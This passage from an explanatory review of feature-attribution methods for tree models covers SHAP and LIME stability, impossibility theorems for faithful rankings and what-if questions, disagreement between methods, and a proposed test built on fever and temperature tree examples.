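LIME was less stable with every model, probably in part because its sampling adds noise. The results also depend on how the data were prepared. On the staff-turnover data, adding artificial cases of people who left reduced SHAP's stability with LightGBM from 0.94 to 0.70.

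The last column calls for caution. If a patient's temperature is 37.9 °C and the threshold is 38 °C, random errors of half a degree will push about four in ten copies of the record over the threshold. The model's output changes for those copies, so a faithful explanation should change too. Văduva and colleagues recognise that their measure reflects the model as well as the explanation method. A manager who wants dependable reasons may not care which of the two is unstable, but the difference matters in a test of fidelity.

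The scores also depend on the choice of measure. When the same explanations were scored by the largest change relative to the noise, CatBoost scored 0.31 and the random forest 0.84. On the paper's own measure, averaged over both ways of preparing the data, the two scored 0.92 and 0.93.

### When retraining changes the ranking

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. Suppose that training sometimes produces a model that relies more on income and sometimes one that relies more on debt. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and debt first for the other, so it changes with retraining and is not stable. A ranking can avoid this conflict only by leaving the two features tied, which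 makes it incomplete.

In a simplified model of boosted trees, the first feature chosen from a correlated pair gets 1 / (1 − ρ²) times as much credit as the other, where ρ is their correlation. With a correlation of 0.9, the ratio is about 5 to 1. In random forests, the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable feature rankings.

Caraker and colleagues point out that SHAP calculates each model's values correctly, so the instability comes from training. They recommend averaging SHAP importances over at least 25 models. The average shows what models trained on these data tend to use, but it can be wrong about the model a lender has deployed. If the lender wants stable reasons for its decisions, it could instead deploy the average of those models and explain that averaged model.

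SHAP explanations can differ even more between different types of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) made 93,510 comparisons, across 24 datasets, between models that gave the same predictions. The rank correlation between their SHAP scores was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the comparisons. Tree models' scores agreed more with each other than with those of linear models. Two models can predict the same class for every available case and still compute different functions, so this disagreement is not a failure of fidelity either.

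### Bilodeau's impossibility theorem

People often use attributions to answer what-if questions, such as whether a higher income would raise a credit score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for sufficiently flexible models, a broad class of attribution methods cannot answer such questions reliably. The theorem applies to methods that are both:

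- **Complete:** the scores always pass the adding-up test.
- **Linear:** if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

SHAP meets both conditions. The proof covers interventional SHAP, and Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional version.

Suppose a user sees only the scores and has to decide which of two ways a model behaves near an input, such as whether its output rises or falls with income. The theorem states that

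specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

where sensitivity and specificity are the worst-case chances of being right when the model behaves in one way or the other. A coin flip gives 0.5 for both, so no rule for reading the scores can guarantee a better result than guessing.

The theorem assumes that some background cases lie outside the neighbourhood and that the class of models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside it with straight-line pieces outside it. One can then choose the model's behaviour near the input and adjust its output elsewhere until the score reaches any desired value. Two models with opposite behaviour near the input can therefore have the same score.

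Tree ensembles produce steps, not continuous straight lines, so the theorem as stated does not cover them, but the same construction is easy to build from steps. The three trees below use only temperature, and a quarter of the patients fall in each temperature range.

| Temperature | Tree A | Tree B | Tree C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 37 °C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 37–38 °C | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| 38–39 °C | 40 | 40 | 40 |
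| Above 39 °C | 80 | 0 | 40 |

Trees A, B and C each have an average output of 30. A patient at 38.5 °C scores 40 in all three, so SHAP gives temperature +10 in each. If the patient's temperature were one degree higher, the score would rise to 80 in tree A, fall to 0 in tree B and stay at 40 in tree C. The +10 is correct for all three trees, but the user cannot tell from it which of these would happen.

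Path attribution also gives +10. LIME does not satisfy the theorem's conditions, but it would also give the three trees equal coefficients if its default bins had the same boundaries as the table. With binning switched off, it could distinguish a rising slope from a falling one. The decision path distinguishes tree C from the others because tree C only tests whether the temperature is above 37 °C, which guarantees the same output for all higher values. For trees A and B, the path shows the limits of the range but not the output beyond them. Reading the whole tree answers the question for all three trees.

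We can test how a feature such as temperature affects a prediction by running the model again with a different value. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend direct queries like this, and calculate that checking ten features of a smooth model could take about 20,000 queries. A tree ensemble needs far fewer to answer a question about one feature. If the other features are fixed, the ensemble's output can change only at that feature's thresholds, so one query in each interval between thresholds shows every output the feature can produce.

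The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained models might be easier to interpret. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and tested 20 cases per network. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and other local methods sometimes did much better, particularly on tabular data, but also failed in many cases. The experiments included no trees, so they don't show how often SHAP would mislead users of a real forest.

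### How often methods disagree about one model

SHAP and LIME often explain the same model differently. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, the two methods' lists of the ten most important features had eight in common. Two lists of ten drawn at random from the study's 17 features would share about six. Among the eight shared features, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.43, too weak to rule out chance with so few features. LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owned a home outright, ranked eleventh for SHAP.

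*Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) compared explanations of tree-based models. On German credit data, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP ranked the same ten features highest, seven of them in the same positions, while LIME shared only six of the ten. The agreement between the SHAP methods doesn't independently confirm either result, because both methods estimate the same kind of quantity. LIME was the most stable method in this study's test, but it was less stable than SHAP in a test by Văduva and colleagues, who used a different measure.

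Krishna and colleagues found in 2022, according to Thackshanaramana, that disagreements between explanation methods were substantial and that practitioners had no reliable way to resolve them. Taking a vote among methods would not help much, since three versions of SHAP would always outvote LIME. Asking which method suits the user's question is more useful.

### A fair test for trees

Nobody knows the correct explanation for most complex models, but with trees a tester can record every path and calculate the output for any input. Lundberg and colleagues used this to check their fast TreeSHAP algorithm against a slow calculation of every term, on thousands of random models with fewer than 15 features. The comparison showed that the program calculated the intended values, but not that those values were the answer to any particular question.

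A fair test would fix the question first and then work out the answer from the model. For a patient with only a fever, the fever-first tree gives these answers:

| Question | How to find the answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which tests did the tree run? | Record the path | Fever, then cough |
| What would the score be without the fever? | Change the value and run the tree | 0, the same as now |
| What would the score be with a cough too? | Change the value and run the tree | 80 |
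| Which symptom value guarantees the score? | Check every leaf that remains reachable | No cough |
| How much does each symptom move the average score? | Average over both orders | Fever +10, cough −30 |

The path answers the first question. The sufficient reason answers the fourth and also the second, because without a cough the score is always 0, with or without a fever. SHAP answers the last question by definition, but someone who used its +10 to answer the second would wrongly expect the score to fall by 10 points.

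Answering the first three questions takes only a few runs of the model, so a tester could do it for an ensemble of any size. The last two could require a small ensemble, or a limited set of features and background cases, to keep the exact calculation manageable.

The test should also include pairs of trees that compute the same function but order their splits differently. Only explanations of the procedure should differ within a pair. Random rankings would show how well a method could do by luck, and repeated runs would separate sampling noise from real differences. When the question is about the effect of changing a feature, the changes should cross the trees' thresholds and produce plausible cases.

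Finally, the tester could give people the explanation without the model and ask them the same questions. Separate groups could receive SHAP scores, LIME coefficients, merged paths or sufficient reasons. Their answers would show how much of the model's behaviour people can predict from each kind of explanation, which neither a deletion test nor a sum can measure.
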